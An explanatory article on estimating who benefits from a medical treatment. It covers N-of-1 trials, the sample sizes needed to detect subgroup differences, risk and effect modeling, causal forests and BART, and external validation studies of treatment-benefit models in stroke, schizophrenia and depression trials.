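The invented example with two blood pressure drugs shows how these losses add up. Perfect knowledge of how each patient responds would improve the average result by 3.2 mm Hg, and trying each drug once achieves 1.4 of that. If only half the patients then follow the result, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.7. A trial would need thousands of patients to detect a difference that small reliably. The difference is even smaller if usual care already includes trying another drug when the first doesn't work well. So the disappointing results don't show that people respond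 alike, or that N-of-1 trials give wrong answers on average. But anyone who recommends an N-of-1 trial should present it as a way to learn about a treatment, since there is little evidence so far that these trials improve health.

### One patient and one change of treatment

Most people's records contain nothing like a randomized series of treatment switches, because most people start a treatment once, for a reason, and stay on it. *Personalized Oncology*, which analyzes the records of one woman with metastatic breast cancer, shows how much a researcher has to assume to estimate an effect from such records.

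The woman had been taking three cancer drugs for about nine months when her doctors added a fourth, fulvestrant. A tumor marker in her blood was measured 12 times before the change and 11 times after it. A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, so *Personalized Oncology* uses two equations. One predicts each marker level from current and recent treatment, the previous marker level and the size of the tumors. The other predicts tumor size from its previous value and from treatment. The researchers used these equations to simulate the later period 500 times with and without fulvestrant. In these simulations, the marker was 38.1 units lower with the drug, with a 95% interval from 57.9 to 18.4 lower. This estimate is about 20% smaller than the simple difference between the before and after averages.

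The estimate is correct only if the following assumptions hold:

- The equations have the right form, and their coefficients stay the same throughout, although the cancer may change.
- Tumor size stayed constant between scans, which were about three months apart.
- The doctors' reasons for adding fulvestrant were unrelated to where the marker was heading. They cited a steadily active estrogen signal in the tumor, not a sudden rise in the marker, which makes this more plausible.
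- Nothing else that affects the marker changed at around the same time.

The last assumption can't be tested with these data. The woman was on fulvestrant for every measurement after day 875 and for none before it, so if her diet or another illness had also changed that week, the analysis could not have separated the effect of that change from the drug's. The 95% interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only the noise that remains if the equations are right. In addition, the outcome is a blood marker, which doctors don't regard as definitive evidence that a cancer treatment works.

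### Differences that lasted and differences that vanished

Before joining SAMSON, the participants had taken a statin, felt ill within two weeks, and stopped. This experience was weaker evidence of harm than it looked, because they knew what they were taking, many expected side effects, and, as Herrett and colleagues point out, aches are common at the age when people take statins. When researchers hid the tablets' contents and repeated the comparison, almost all of the apparent harm also occurred with a placebo.

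In PHYSIC, patients still differed in how they responded to the drugs when the same precautions were in place. Patients could not easily influence the readings by expecting a drug to work, because they didn't know which drug they were taking and a monitor recorded the outcome. The differences appeared only for some pairs of drugs. If a patient's blood pressure was 8 mm Hg lower on candesartan than on lisinopril, that result would look as convincing as a similar gap between candesartan and amlodipine, but it would be much more likely to be noise.

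The trials also addressed different questions. PHYSIC measured how much effects differ between people, while the main results of SAMSON and StatinWISE are averages, which could hide a few people whom statins harm. In StatinWISE, the most likely people are the 17 who scored at least a point higher on the statin. Repeating the whole trial with them would help to show whether the statin caused their symptoms. If their results were due to chance, only two or three of them should score at least a point higher again, but if the statin was the cause, most of them should.

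## Statistical models that estimate who benefits more

Repeating a comparison within each person takes months, and is impossible for a treatment such as surgery. A faster method is to fit a statistical model to data from a trial in which each person received only one treatment. The model estimates how the average effect changes with characteristics such as age, sex and current blood pressure. For a new patient, the result may look personal, but it is a conditional average effect, meaning the average effect among people who share her recorded characteristics.

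The term "individualized treatment effects" can hide the fact that these models estimate effects for groups of similar patients, because few patients are likely to notice the difference between "individualized" and "individual". Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, use the term for effects in subgroups of patients with particular characteristics. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), in *The PATH Statement Explanation and Elaboration Document*, also say "individualized" but deliberately avoid "individual", because it suggests that a trial can estimate effects for single people.

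According to *Predicting Individual Treatment Effects* (Jaki, Chang and colleagues, 2024), for a prediction to equal the individual effect, the model would need exactly the right formulas for the outcome with and without the treatment. Both outcomes would also have to be unaffected by anything outside those formulas, including chance, which is never true of blood pressure.

### Why subgroups mislead

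The simplest approach is to split a trial's participants into two groups, such as women and men, and compare the treatment's effect between them. Suppose a drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 mm Hg on average, and readings have a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg. A trial of about 125 people has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

Finding a difference between women and men is much harder. With N people in the trial, the overall effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people. If half the participants are women, the difference between the women's effect and the men's involves four averages, each from N/4 people. The standard errors are:

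overall effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

difference between the two effects: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The second is twice the first. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. Detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many:

| Fall in women | Fall in men | Difference | People needed |
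|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 125 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 500 |
| 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2,000 |

Andrew Gelman explains this arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He considers the bottom row a reasonable default, assuming that a treatment that works usually has fairly similar effects in both groups. If the drug works in only one group, a small trial is enough, as the top row shows.

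Suppose the bottom row is right but the trial has only 125 people. The true difference between women and men is 3, but the standard error of the estimated difference is 4.3, so only an estimate of at least 8.4 is significant. The trial has about a 10% chance of producing a significant estimate, and such estimates average about 10. A trial this small will therefore probably miss the difference, and will greatly exaggerate any difference it does find.

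Testing many subgroups makes false positives more likely. If a drug affects everyone equally, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* describes simulated trials in which the effect depended on one characteristic but not on three others. With 400 patients per arm, the trials detected the real difference 10% of the time and found at least one false difference 14% of the time.

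Another common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and conclude that the drug works only in the one with a significant result. In a trial of 500 people, the drug might lower blood pressure by 4.5 in women, which is statistically significant, and by 2.5 in men, which is not. But the difference between the two effects is 2, with a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be due to chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of a widely used guideline for reporting trials, recommends testing whether the effects differ. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used such a test.

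*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* recommends testing few subgroups and reporting how many false positives to expect. This is sound advice, but it doesn't reduce the shortage of data.

### Predicting risk first

Risk modeling estimates who benefits more without searching for characteristics that change the effect. In its simplest form, it uses all of a person's recorded characteristics together to predict her risk without treatment, then applies the same relative effect to everyone.

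Suppose a drug cuts the ten-year risk of a heart attack by 25%. The benefit is 0.5 percentage points for someone with a 2% risk and 5 points for someone with a 20% risk. Doctors would have to treat 200 people like the first to have one fewer heart attack, but only 20 like the second.

The difference matters most when a treatment also does harm. If the drug causes serious bleeding in 1% of everyone who takes it, and a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, then people with a heart attack risk below 4% are better off without it on average. A trial in people with an average risk of 8% would show a clear net benefit, even if many of them had a risk below 4%.

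In this simple form, the method needs no trial data on how the effect varies. Kent and colleagues call it "risk magnification" and suggest that using a heart-risk calculator to choose patients for statins is an example. They consider a constant relative effect a strong assumption, because people at high and low risk differ in many ways, perhaps including the causes of their heart attacks. The estimated benefit also depends on which relative measure stays constant. If the drug cuts the odds by 25% rather than the risk, the person with a 20% risk gains 4.2 points instead of 5.

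What Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, mean by risk modeling includes a check of this assumption. Researchers calculate a predicted risk for everyone in a trial and then see how the treatment effect changes with it. They can fit this equation, where h is the predicted risk on the log-odds scale and T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others:

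log-odds of the outcome = α + βT + γh + δhT

The coefficient δ shows whether the relative effect changes with risk. Researchers can also divide participants into quarters by predicted risk and compare treated with untreated people in each quarter.

The RITA-3 trial compared invasive with non-invasive care for patients with acute heart disease. The riskiest eighth of patients had about eight times as many bad outcomes as the safest quarter. Invasive care did more good than harm in the high-risk group but did not benefit low-risk patients.

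The PATH Statement is the work of a panel of 16, mostly researchers, and much of it concerns when and how to use risk modeling:

- Use it mainly when a trial has already shown an overall effect. Kent and colleagues cite a study of 18 trials without one, in which risk modeling produced nothing clinically useful.
- It is most valuable when risk varies widely between patients, and when the treatment has harms or burdens that come close to canceling its average benefit.
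- Prefer a good risk model from outside the trial. If there is none, build one from all the participants, ignoring which treatment they received.
- Report benefits and harms at each level of risk, and base decisions on the change in absolute risk.

Including treated people when building a model of risk without treatment helps avoid a bias. A model built only on the untreated group also fits some of that group's bad luck, so the untreated people it labels high-risk include some who did badly by chance. This makes treatment look better than it is for high-risk people.

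*Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, which applied the method to a large stroke trial, notes that a risk model has another advantage over ordinary subgroups, because it combines risk factors that tend to occur together in the same patients. However, a characteristic can change the predicted effect only by changing the predicted risk. For example, a gene that makes the body break down a drug quickly, but does not otherwise influence heart attacks, would not affect the prediction.

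### Modeling the effect directly

Effect modeling lets each characteristic change the effect in its own way. Several general procedures for it, called meta-learners, work with almost any prediction method.

The T-learner (T for "two") builds one model from the treated people and another from the untreated. To estimate the effect for a new patient, it predicts her outcome with each model and subtracts one prediction from the other.

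The weakness of the T-learner is that the two models make separate mistakes. In population A, the drug lowered everyone's pressure by 6, and people who ate a lot of salt had readings 6 higher than the others with or without it. Suppose the treated model picks up the role of salt, but the untreated model, because of noisy data, leaves it out and predicts 153 for everybody:

| | Predicted with the drug | Predicted without it | Estimated effect | True effect |
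|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a lot of salt | 150 | 153 | −3 | −6 |
| Eats little salt | 144 | 153 | −9 | −6 |

The drug now appears to work three times as well in people who eat little salt. Lipkovich and colleagues warn that tuning a separate model for each arm can cause large biases of this kind.

The S-learner (S for "single") fits one model to everyone's data and includes the treatment as one more characteristic. It predicts the patient's outcome once with the treatment and once without it, then takes the difference. Both predictions use the same learned relationship between salt and the outcome, so errors about salt mostly cancel. But many prediction methods ignore weak predictors, so if the treatment has only a small effect, the model may estimate almost no effect for anyone.

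The R-learner removes the predictable part of the outcome before it looks for effects:

1. Predict each person's outcome from her characteristics, ignoring treatment. Call this m(x).
2. Work out her probability of receiving the treatment, e(x). In a trial with a coin flip it is ½.
3. Find the effect function τ(x) that makes the sum of (Y − m(x) − (T − e(x)) × τ(x))² as small as possible.

In population A, among people who eat a lot of salt, a treated person measures 150 and an untreated person measures 156, and m(x) is halfway between, at 153. The treated person is 3 below m(x) and has a T − e(x) of ½, while the untreated person is 3 above and has a T − e(x) of −½, so an effect of −6 fits both exactly. For people who eat little salt, m(x) is 147 and the estimated effect is again −6, so salt no longer appears to change the effect.

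### Causal forests and honest estimates

A causal forest is a large collection of decision trees. An ordinary decision tree divides people using yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 60, chosen to best separate high outcomes from low ones. In a causal tree, the questions are chosen to separate large treatment effects from small ones. For each possible question, the algorithm estimates the effect in each of the two resulting groups by comparing treated with untreated people. It keeps the question for which the two effects differ most, allowing for group size, and then repeats the search within each group.

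A single tree is unstable because a few unusual patients can change its first question and therefore all the later ones. A forest grows hundreds or thousands of trees, each from a random part of the data. For a new patient, it finds the trial participants who most often end up in the same final group as her. It then compares the treated and untreated participants among them, giving the closest matches the most weight.

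Searching for the largest difference creates the same problem as testing many subgroups. Suppose the drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 6 mm Hg, and an algorithm tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the 125 people into halves. The largest difference in estimated effect between halves will typically be about 9 mm Hg, all of it noise. If the algorithm used the same people to estimate the effects, its estimates would include this false difference.

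Causal forests therefore usually divide the data for each tree in two. They use one part to choose the questions and the other to estimate the effects in the resulting groups. The people in the second part had no influence on the choice of questions, so noise in their data is as likely to shrink the difference between groups as to enlarge it. Statisticians call such estimates "honest". The drawback is that each step uses only half the data.

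### Bayesian trees and conformal intervals

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small trees. The method starts by assuming that each tree contributes only a little, a form of shrinkage, so it takes strong evidence to produce a large difference between people. BART also produces many versions of the model that are consistent with the data. Each version gives an estimate of the treatment's effect on the patient, and the spread of these estimates gives an interval.

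Jaki and colleagues used BART as a T-learner on data from 23 trials in ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The data included 17 characteristics of each of 2,910 people, of whom 1,766 received experimental treatments and 1,144 received control treatments. The outcome was how fast patients lost physical abilities. The estimated effects ranged from clear benefit to clear harm, and varied more than in any of 1,000 randomly shuffled versions of the data (p < 0.001). For about 40% of patients, the 80% interval excluded zero, which Jaki and colleagues would count as a clear recommendation.

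That figure deserves caution, because even accurate 80% intervals miss the true value one time in five. Jaki and colleagues also warn that their analysis did not account for differences between the 23 trials, so they present it only as an illustration. An interval from BART normally describes uncertainty about the average effect among similar people, whose individual effects can lie far outside it.

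Conformal intervals are designed to contain the individual effect itself. Researchers build a model without some of the participants, then measure how far its predictions are from those people's actual outcomes. If 95% of the errors are below 20 mm Hg, they give each new prediction a range of 20 mm Hg on either side. These ranges will contain about 95% of new outcomes if the new people come from the same population, even if the model is poor.

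Suppose the model predicts that the user's blood pressure will be 144 with the drug and 150 without it. Her range is 124 to 164 with the drug and 130 to 170 without it. Each range has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so there is at least a 90% chance that both are right. If they are, the drug's effect on her is between a fall of 46 (124 − 170) and a rise of 34 (164 − 130).

By contrast, if the trial included 200 people like her, half of them treated, and their readings had a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for their average effect would run from a fall of about 9 to a fall of about 3. Both intervals are correct. The first is so wide mainly because the data never show which two outcomes belong to the same person, so it must allow for every possible pairing. More refined versions can be narrower, but they still can't identify the pairs. The guarantee also holds only on average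 across everyone, so the intervals may fail more often for some kinds of people than for others.

### Scoring a model without seeing the truth

Nobody can compare an estimated effect with the true one, and checking the predicted outcomes isn't enough. Jaki and colleagues point out that a T-learner's two models can each pass a validation test even when the difference between their predictions isn't valid. If the true effect is 2 mm Hg, two models whose predictions are each off by 3 mm Hg may seem excellent, but the effect estimated from them can still be badly wrong.

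Researchers use several indirect tests, all of which need randomized participants whose data did not go into the model.

One way to check such a model is to sort trial participants into fifths by estimated effect, then compare treated with untreated people in each fifth. Suppose a model predicts that treatment lowers blood pressure by an average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 mm Hg in the five groups, and the trial finds reductions of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. The model gets the overall average right but greatly exaggerates the differences between people.

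Another test, the "c-for-benefit", checks how well a model ranks people by benefit. Analysts pair each treated person with an untreated person who has a similar estimated effect, and treat the difference between their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit. They then compare the pairs two at a time, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even a perfect model of the conditional average effect would score below 1, because the two people in a pair also differ by chance.

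A third approach replaces the missing effect with a stand-in that is right on average. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, the stand-in is 2Y for a treated person and −2Y for an untreated one, where Y is the person's outcome. In population A, the mean reading is 147 with the drug and 153 without it, so the stand-ins average 294 and −306, and the average of those is −6, the correct effect. The stand-in for any one person is far from a plausible effect, but its noise adds the same amount, on average, to every model's squared error. The model with the smallest error is therefore probably the closest to the true conditional averages, though the size of the error does not show how close it is. Researchers can reduce the noise by subtracting predicted outcomes first, as the R-learner does.

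Researchers can also evaluate a model's treatment recommendations instead of its estimates of benefit. They use the results of trial participants whose random assignment matched the model's recommendation to estimate how everyone would fare if doctors followed it. A fair test compares this estimate with treating everybody or nobody, since any rule that recommends a good drug to most people will look successful.

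All these tests concern averages. In population B, treatment produces a fall of 12 in half the people and no fall in the other half. A model that predicts a fall of 6 for everyone would pass the calibration test perfectly but be wrong by 6 for every person.

### Eighteen methods on simulated education trials

In a simulation, researchers create the effects themselves, so they can compare each method's estimates with the true effects. Miratrix, Polskaia and colleagues tested 18 methods this way in *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials* (2025). They started from real trials of two American programs, Career Academies for high school students and ASAP for community college students. From each, they built an artificial population of 100,000 people with realistic characteristics and outcomes.

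To avoid favoring one kind of method, the researchers fitted nine different models to the real data and used each model's estimates in turn as the true effects. In the main scenarios, they scaled the variation in effects to 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, or 10 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes. They then simulated trials of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 people, 100 times for each scenario, and used every method to estimate the effects for 10,000 other people.

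The table gives results for some of the methods. It measures error against the median method, which scores 100. The rank correlation would be 1 if a method put everyone in the right order and 0 if the order were random. (The lasso is a form of regression that drops weak predictors.)

| Method | Typical error | How often it beat giving everyone the average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, S-learner | 83 | 97% | 0.55 |
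| Causal forest | 90 | 95% | 0.52 |
| Lasso, R-learner | 90 | 86% | 0.43 |
| Average effect for everyone | 109 | | |
| Ordinary regression, S-learner | 123 | 37% | 0.48 |
| BART, T-learner | 124 | 28% | 0.50 |

BART was the best method with the S-learner recipe, but with the T-learner recipe it usually did worse than giving everyone the average effect. The T-learner version still ranked people nearly as well, so its main problem was that its estimates of the size of each person's effect were too noisy.

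Miratrix and colleagues conclude that no method predicted individual effects with high accuracy. With a rank correlation of 0.5, about 60% of the people whom a method places in the top fifth belong there, compared with 20% for guessing. This accuracy could help a college decide whom to invite first to a program with limited places, but Miratrix and colleagues doubt it is enough for high-stakes decisions about individuals.

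The estimates improved modestly. For earnings in the Career Academies data, using the average effect for everyone gave a typical error of 0.19 standard deviations, and BART as an S-learner reduced this to 0.15. That method's rank correlation rose from 0.45 in trials with 1,000 people to 0.66 in trials with 5,000. Adding irrelevant characteristics lowered it from 0.59 with the smallest set to 0.50 with the largest.

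Even these results overstate how well the methods would estimate individual effects in practice, because Miratrix and colleagues assumed that six recorded characteristics fully determined each person's effect. The best method's estimates accounted for about 41% of the variance in the true effects. If those characteristics explained only half of the real variation in effects between people, and the rest were unrelated to them, that share would fall to about 20%.

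The team also applied BART to the real Career Academies data from 1,254 people. A simple subgroup comparison found that the program raised average monthly earnings by $230 for men and $73 for women. BART's estimates were closer together, at $203 for men and $115 for women. Its estimates were negative for some women, which Miratrix and colleagues say suggests potential harm. Three other methods also found larger effects for men. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all four methods used data from the same people, and any chance pattern in the data would have affected them all.

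### Risk modeling against effect modeling

When the PATH panel met, there was little evidence on whether risk modeling or effect modeling works better. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) has since compared them directly, using simulated trials of 500, 2,000 and 5,000 people with a yes-or-no outcome and six characteristics. The simulations covered 25 scenarios with 1,000 runs each, and both approaches used lasso regression. In most scenarios, neither model had exactly the right form.

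The scenarios differed mainly in whether the characteristics predicted risk, changed the relative effect (on the odds scale), or did both. The table shows the typical error in the estimated benefit, in percentage points, for scenarios with a realistic spread of risks. The first figure in each cell is for risk modeling and the second for effect modeling.

| What the six characteristics do | 500 people | 2,000 people | 5,000 people |
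|---|---|---|---|
| All predict risk only | 5 / 8 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| All do both | 7 / 9 | 5 / 6 | 4 / 4 |
| Four do both, two predict risk only | 6 / 8 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Three do both, two predict risk only, one changes the effect only | 9 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 7 / 3 |

With 500 people, risk modeling was at least as accurate as effect modeling in every scenario. Risk modeling uses a single coefficient to describe how the effect varies, while effect modeling estimates one for each characteristic, which makes its estimates noisier. With 5,000 people, effect modeling did better in about half the scenarios and risk modeling in about a quarter.

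In the bottom row, one characteristic changes the effect without predicting risk. Risk modeling can't detect it, however large the trial, so its error stays at 7 points, while that of effect modeling falls to 3. Philipona and colleagues believe that such characteristics are very rare. If they are right, their results support the PATH panel's preference for risk modeling in trials of ordinary size. But a simulation can't test this judgment about medicine, which may hold for some drugs and not others.

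The errors were also large compared with the benefits. A treatment that halves a risk of 35%, the median in these scenarios, lowers it by 17.5 percentage points, so an error of 5 to 9 points could easily change a decision about a treatment with serious side effects. Philipona and colleagues note that most clinical trials have fewer than 500 participants. They tested only regression models, and more flexible methods generally need even more data.

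## Whether personalized predictions hold up in new data

A model that estimates who benefits most from a treatment will nearly always show differences in benefit among the people whose data were used to build it, since chance alone produces some. To learn whether the differences are real, researchers have to test the finished model on other people, either participants they set aside from the same trial at the start or participants in a different study (external validation).

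### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

One of the largest tests of this kind used two trials of aspirin started within 48 hours of a stroke. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients in 16 countries, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial enrolled 21,106 in China. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on these trials, including T-learners, S-learners, causal forests and two kinds of neural network. The researchers built the models on a random two-thirds of each trial's patients, using characteristics such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and checked them on the other third.

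In the international trial, the outcome was whether a patient was dead or dependent on others after six months. One of the scores was the c-for-benefit, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another, a version of R-squared, summarizes how well estimated effects match observed ones in groups of patients. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than giving everyone the average effect scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. These are the results for five of the methods (the X-learner is a more elaborate relative of the T-learner):

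| Method | c-for-benefit, patients used to build it | c-for-benefit, other patients | R-squared, patients used to build it | R-squared, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, T-learner | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −5.86 |
| Logistic regression, T-learner | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| BART, S-learner | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −1.98 |
| BART, X-learner | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

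The random forest ranked the patients it was built on almost perfectly, but ranked held-out patients no better than chance. None of the 17 methods had a c-for-benefit above 0.524 in the held-out patients. Of the 16 methods with an R-squared, 14 had a negative value in those patients. The X-learner with BART had a good R-squared, but one good score out of 16 is weak evidence, especially as the S-learner with BART did badly.

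Some common checks would have missed the problem. Chen and colleagues found that even simple models predicted patients' outcomes accurately, and that most models' estimated effects were distributed similarly in both sets of patients. One of their scores, a variant of the c-for-benefit, also barely changed for most methods. This variant uses predicted outcomes instead of observed ones, so it can stay stable even when a model's estimates of the effect are wrong in both sets.

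The models also failed when Chen and colleagues built them on one trial and tested them on the other. This failure is weaker evidence against them, because the trials differed enough that a model could be right about one and wrong about the other. The international trial gave 300 mg of aspirin a day for two weeks, the Chinese trial gave 160 mg a day for four weeks, and the patients differed in age, stroke severity and stroke type.

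When a single trial is split at random, the two sets of patients differ only by chance, so systematic differences between them can't explain a model's failure. If a model fails across trials, a hospital could rebuild it with data from its own patients. That wouldn't help a model that fails on patients from the trial that produced it, because it was already built with data from the same group. The first version of *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) suggests overfitting as a possible cause, meaning that the models had learned the noise in their data along with any real pattern.

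Other teams have had similar trouble. According to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, two reports applied causal forests to the same two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, and only one found that the effect varied between patients. Two analyses of a trial of blood thinners disagreed in the same way. In another report, the answer changed when the researchers started the algorithm with different random numbers.

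### Whether there was anything to find

Aspirin may do much the same for every stroke patient, in which case no method could have found differences. On average, it reduced the number of patients left dead or dependent by about 13 per 1,000, or 1.3 percentage points. Suppose that it did nothing for half the patients and lowered the risk by 2.6 points, from 60% to 57.4%, for the other half. A model that put every patient in the correct half would have a c-for-benefit of only about 0.52 when comparing pairs from different halves. Even if the effects were 0 and 10 points, its score would be about 0.56. A score near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a method here. Chen and colleagues set an unrealistic standard when they describe scores close to 1 as the sign of a good fit.

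The trials were also small for this purpose. Even if researchers knew in advance which half of the patients had an effect of 0 points and which half had an effect of 2.6, they would need about 45,000 patients to detect the difference 80% of the time. The two trials together had about 40,000.

Chen and colleagues answer that aspirin's effect probably does vary, citing evidence that it inhibits blood clotting less in women after menopause than in men. That evidence falls well short of showing that it prevents fewer deaths in these women. Their better answer is that validation matters whether or not the effect varies. If aspirin works about equally well for everyone, a good method should give everyone roughly the same estimate. Most of these methods instead predicted that aspirin would help some patients and do nothing for others or harm them. A doctor who acted on these predictions would withhold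 a useful drug from some patients for no reason.

The team also simulated trials of about the same size in which patients' characteristics changed the treatment effect. Logistic regression estimated the effects accurately when its formula had the right form, but the causal forest and the random forest T-learner did poorly. So it is possible to estimate individual effects with 20,000 patients, though it helps to know the right form of the formula beforehand.

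### Predicting outcomes in other trials

Researchers have more often tested predictions of how patients will fare, which are easier to check because every patient's outcome is known. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients who had results after four weeks. The models used 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether each patient would be in remission by then.

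They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that the model gets right. Guessing gives 50%.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients who built the model | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
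| Patients in one trial, with a model built on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

The trials covered different groups, including teenagers, older adults and people in their first episode, and remission rates ranged from 24% to 47%. But Chekroud and colleagues found little sign that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials. They suspect that the data lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances, and that outcomes depend heavily on how and where a trial is run. Chekroud later told Psychiatric News that small prediction studies are like phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people, which excite few clinicians because so many of the drugs later fail.

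These models predicted patients' outcomes rather than the drug's effect on them, so even a model that worked in every trial would not have shown who needs the drug. Their failure also doesn't prove that effects are unpredictable, because outcomes depend on the setting, and some of the setting's influence cancels out when researchers compare treated and untreated patients in the same place.

A later study predicted outcomes better. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, built models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in their first episode, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for remission after three months was 63.5% in one direction and 65.7% in the other, an improvement on 54% even though the two groups differed a lot. But the models hardly predicted how much a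 patient would improve. The correlation between predicted and actual percentage change in symptoms was 0.20 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, so the predictions accounted for at most 4% of the variation. Remission means having few symptoms at the end, and people who start with few symptoms are more likely to reach it whatever the drug does.

Most models never undergo external validation. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two reviews of psychiatric prediction studies, in which only 20% and 30% of the studies included it. When researchers do validate a model externally, accuracy usually drops. It fell in all four studies in *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* that included external validation, by about 2 percentage points in one and from 79% to 59% in another.

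Testing a model on people who did not get the treatment can show whether it predicts more than a general tendency to recover. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* describes a model that used brain scans to predict who would improve on ketamine. Its balanced accuracy was 60% in ketamine patients from other sites and 41%, no better than chance, in patients who had received salt water. This suggests that the model detects something specific to ketamine, but the difference between the two groups could still be noise, as differences between subgroups can be.

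### Matching a trial's average

A model of stroke treatment shows that predicted treatment effects can hold up in new data better than the predicted outcomes used to calculate them. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (Herzog, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from the records of 1,275 patients at five European centers, where doctors had decided who got thrombectomy. In this procedure, doctors remove the clot through a blood vessel. The researchers then used the model to predict the results of MR CLEAN, a trial that randomized 500 patients to thrombectomy plus usual care or to usual care alone. A good outcome meant being able to live independently after three months.

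| | Good outcome without thrombectomy | Good outcome with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |
| MR CLEAN | 19.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points |

The predicted benefit is well inside the trial's 95% interval of 5.1 to 21.9 points. This is useful evidence about the average benefit, because a model that had not accounted for how doctors chose patients for the procedure might have predicted no benefit or an enormous one. But the interval is so wide that predictions of 6 or 20 points would also have been inside it.

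The match is also partly luck. For untreated patients, the model predicts good outcomes at twice the real rate of 19%, though Herzog and colleagues call its outcome predictions slightly over-optimistic. Thrombectomy about doubled the odds of a good outcome in the trial, but the model's averages imply that it multiplies them by only about 1.55. Starting from 19%, that would give a benefit of about 8 percentage points. The model came closer to the trial's 13.5 points because its starting rate was too high.

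Agreement on the average can't show that the estimates for individual patients are right. A model that predicted 10.8 points for everybody would match the trial's average equally well, and so would one that predicted 21.6 points for half the patients and zero for the rest, even if it had the two halves reversed.

Herzog and colleagues assumed that thrombectomy has the same relative effect for everyone (on the log-odds scale), as in the simplest risk modeling, so their model could not detect differences in that effect between patients. This was a sensible choice with so few patients. They also showed that treated patients with better predicted chances did better, but this is another test of how well the model predicts outcomes. Testing the predicted effects would mean comparing treated and untreated patients at each level of predicted benefit. With the trial's 500 patients split into fifths,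 each comparison would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, which is larger than the average effect. The claim that these findings support using such models for personalized decisions is therefore premature.

### A ranking that did not help

In *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Schefft, Stuke and colleagues (2026) built a model of treatment benefit using data from 923 people in two trials of an online therapy program. They then applied it unchanged to three more trials, with 364, 170 and 132 people, and compared treated and untreated patients at each level of predicted benefit. The outcome was improvement on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

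The model's ranking seemed to hold up in the three outside trials. In each, the quarter of patients with the highest predicted benefit gained more from therapy than the quarter with the lowest, by 4.4, 2.3 and 1.2 points, although only the first gap was clearly more than chance. The main reason was that people with worse depression at the start benefited more, by about 0.16 points for every extra point on the questionnaire. A causal forest built on the same data could not rank patients by benefit even within the original trials.

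Schefft and colleagues then asked what would happen if doctors withheld the therapy from the quarter of patients predicted to benefit least. The average result was 0.25 to 2 points worse than if everyone had the therapy, because even the lowest quarter benefited, by 1.2 to 8.5 points depending on the trial. Withholding an 8-point benefit from a quarter of patients lowers the overall average by 2 points. So even a correct ranking can't justify refusing a cheap and safe treatment to people who would still gain from it.

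### Subgroup claims that researchers retested

Most claims that a treatment suits some people better than others come from simple subgroup comparisons. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) examined 64 randomized trials whose abstracts made 117 such claims.

- Only 46 of the 117 claims had support from a statistical test of whether the effects in the subgroups differed.
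- Of those 46, the researchers had planned 13 in advance and had corrected one for the number of tests.
- Later trials or pooled analyses had tried to confirm 5 of the 46.
- None of the 5 held up.

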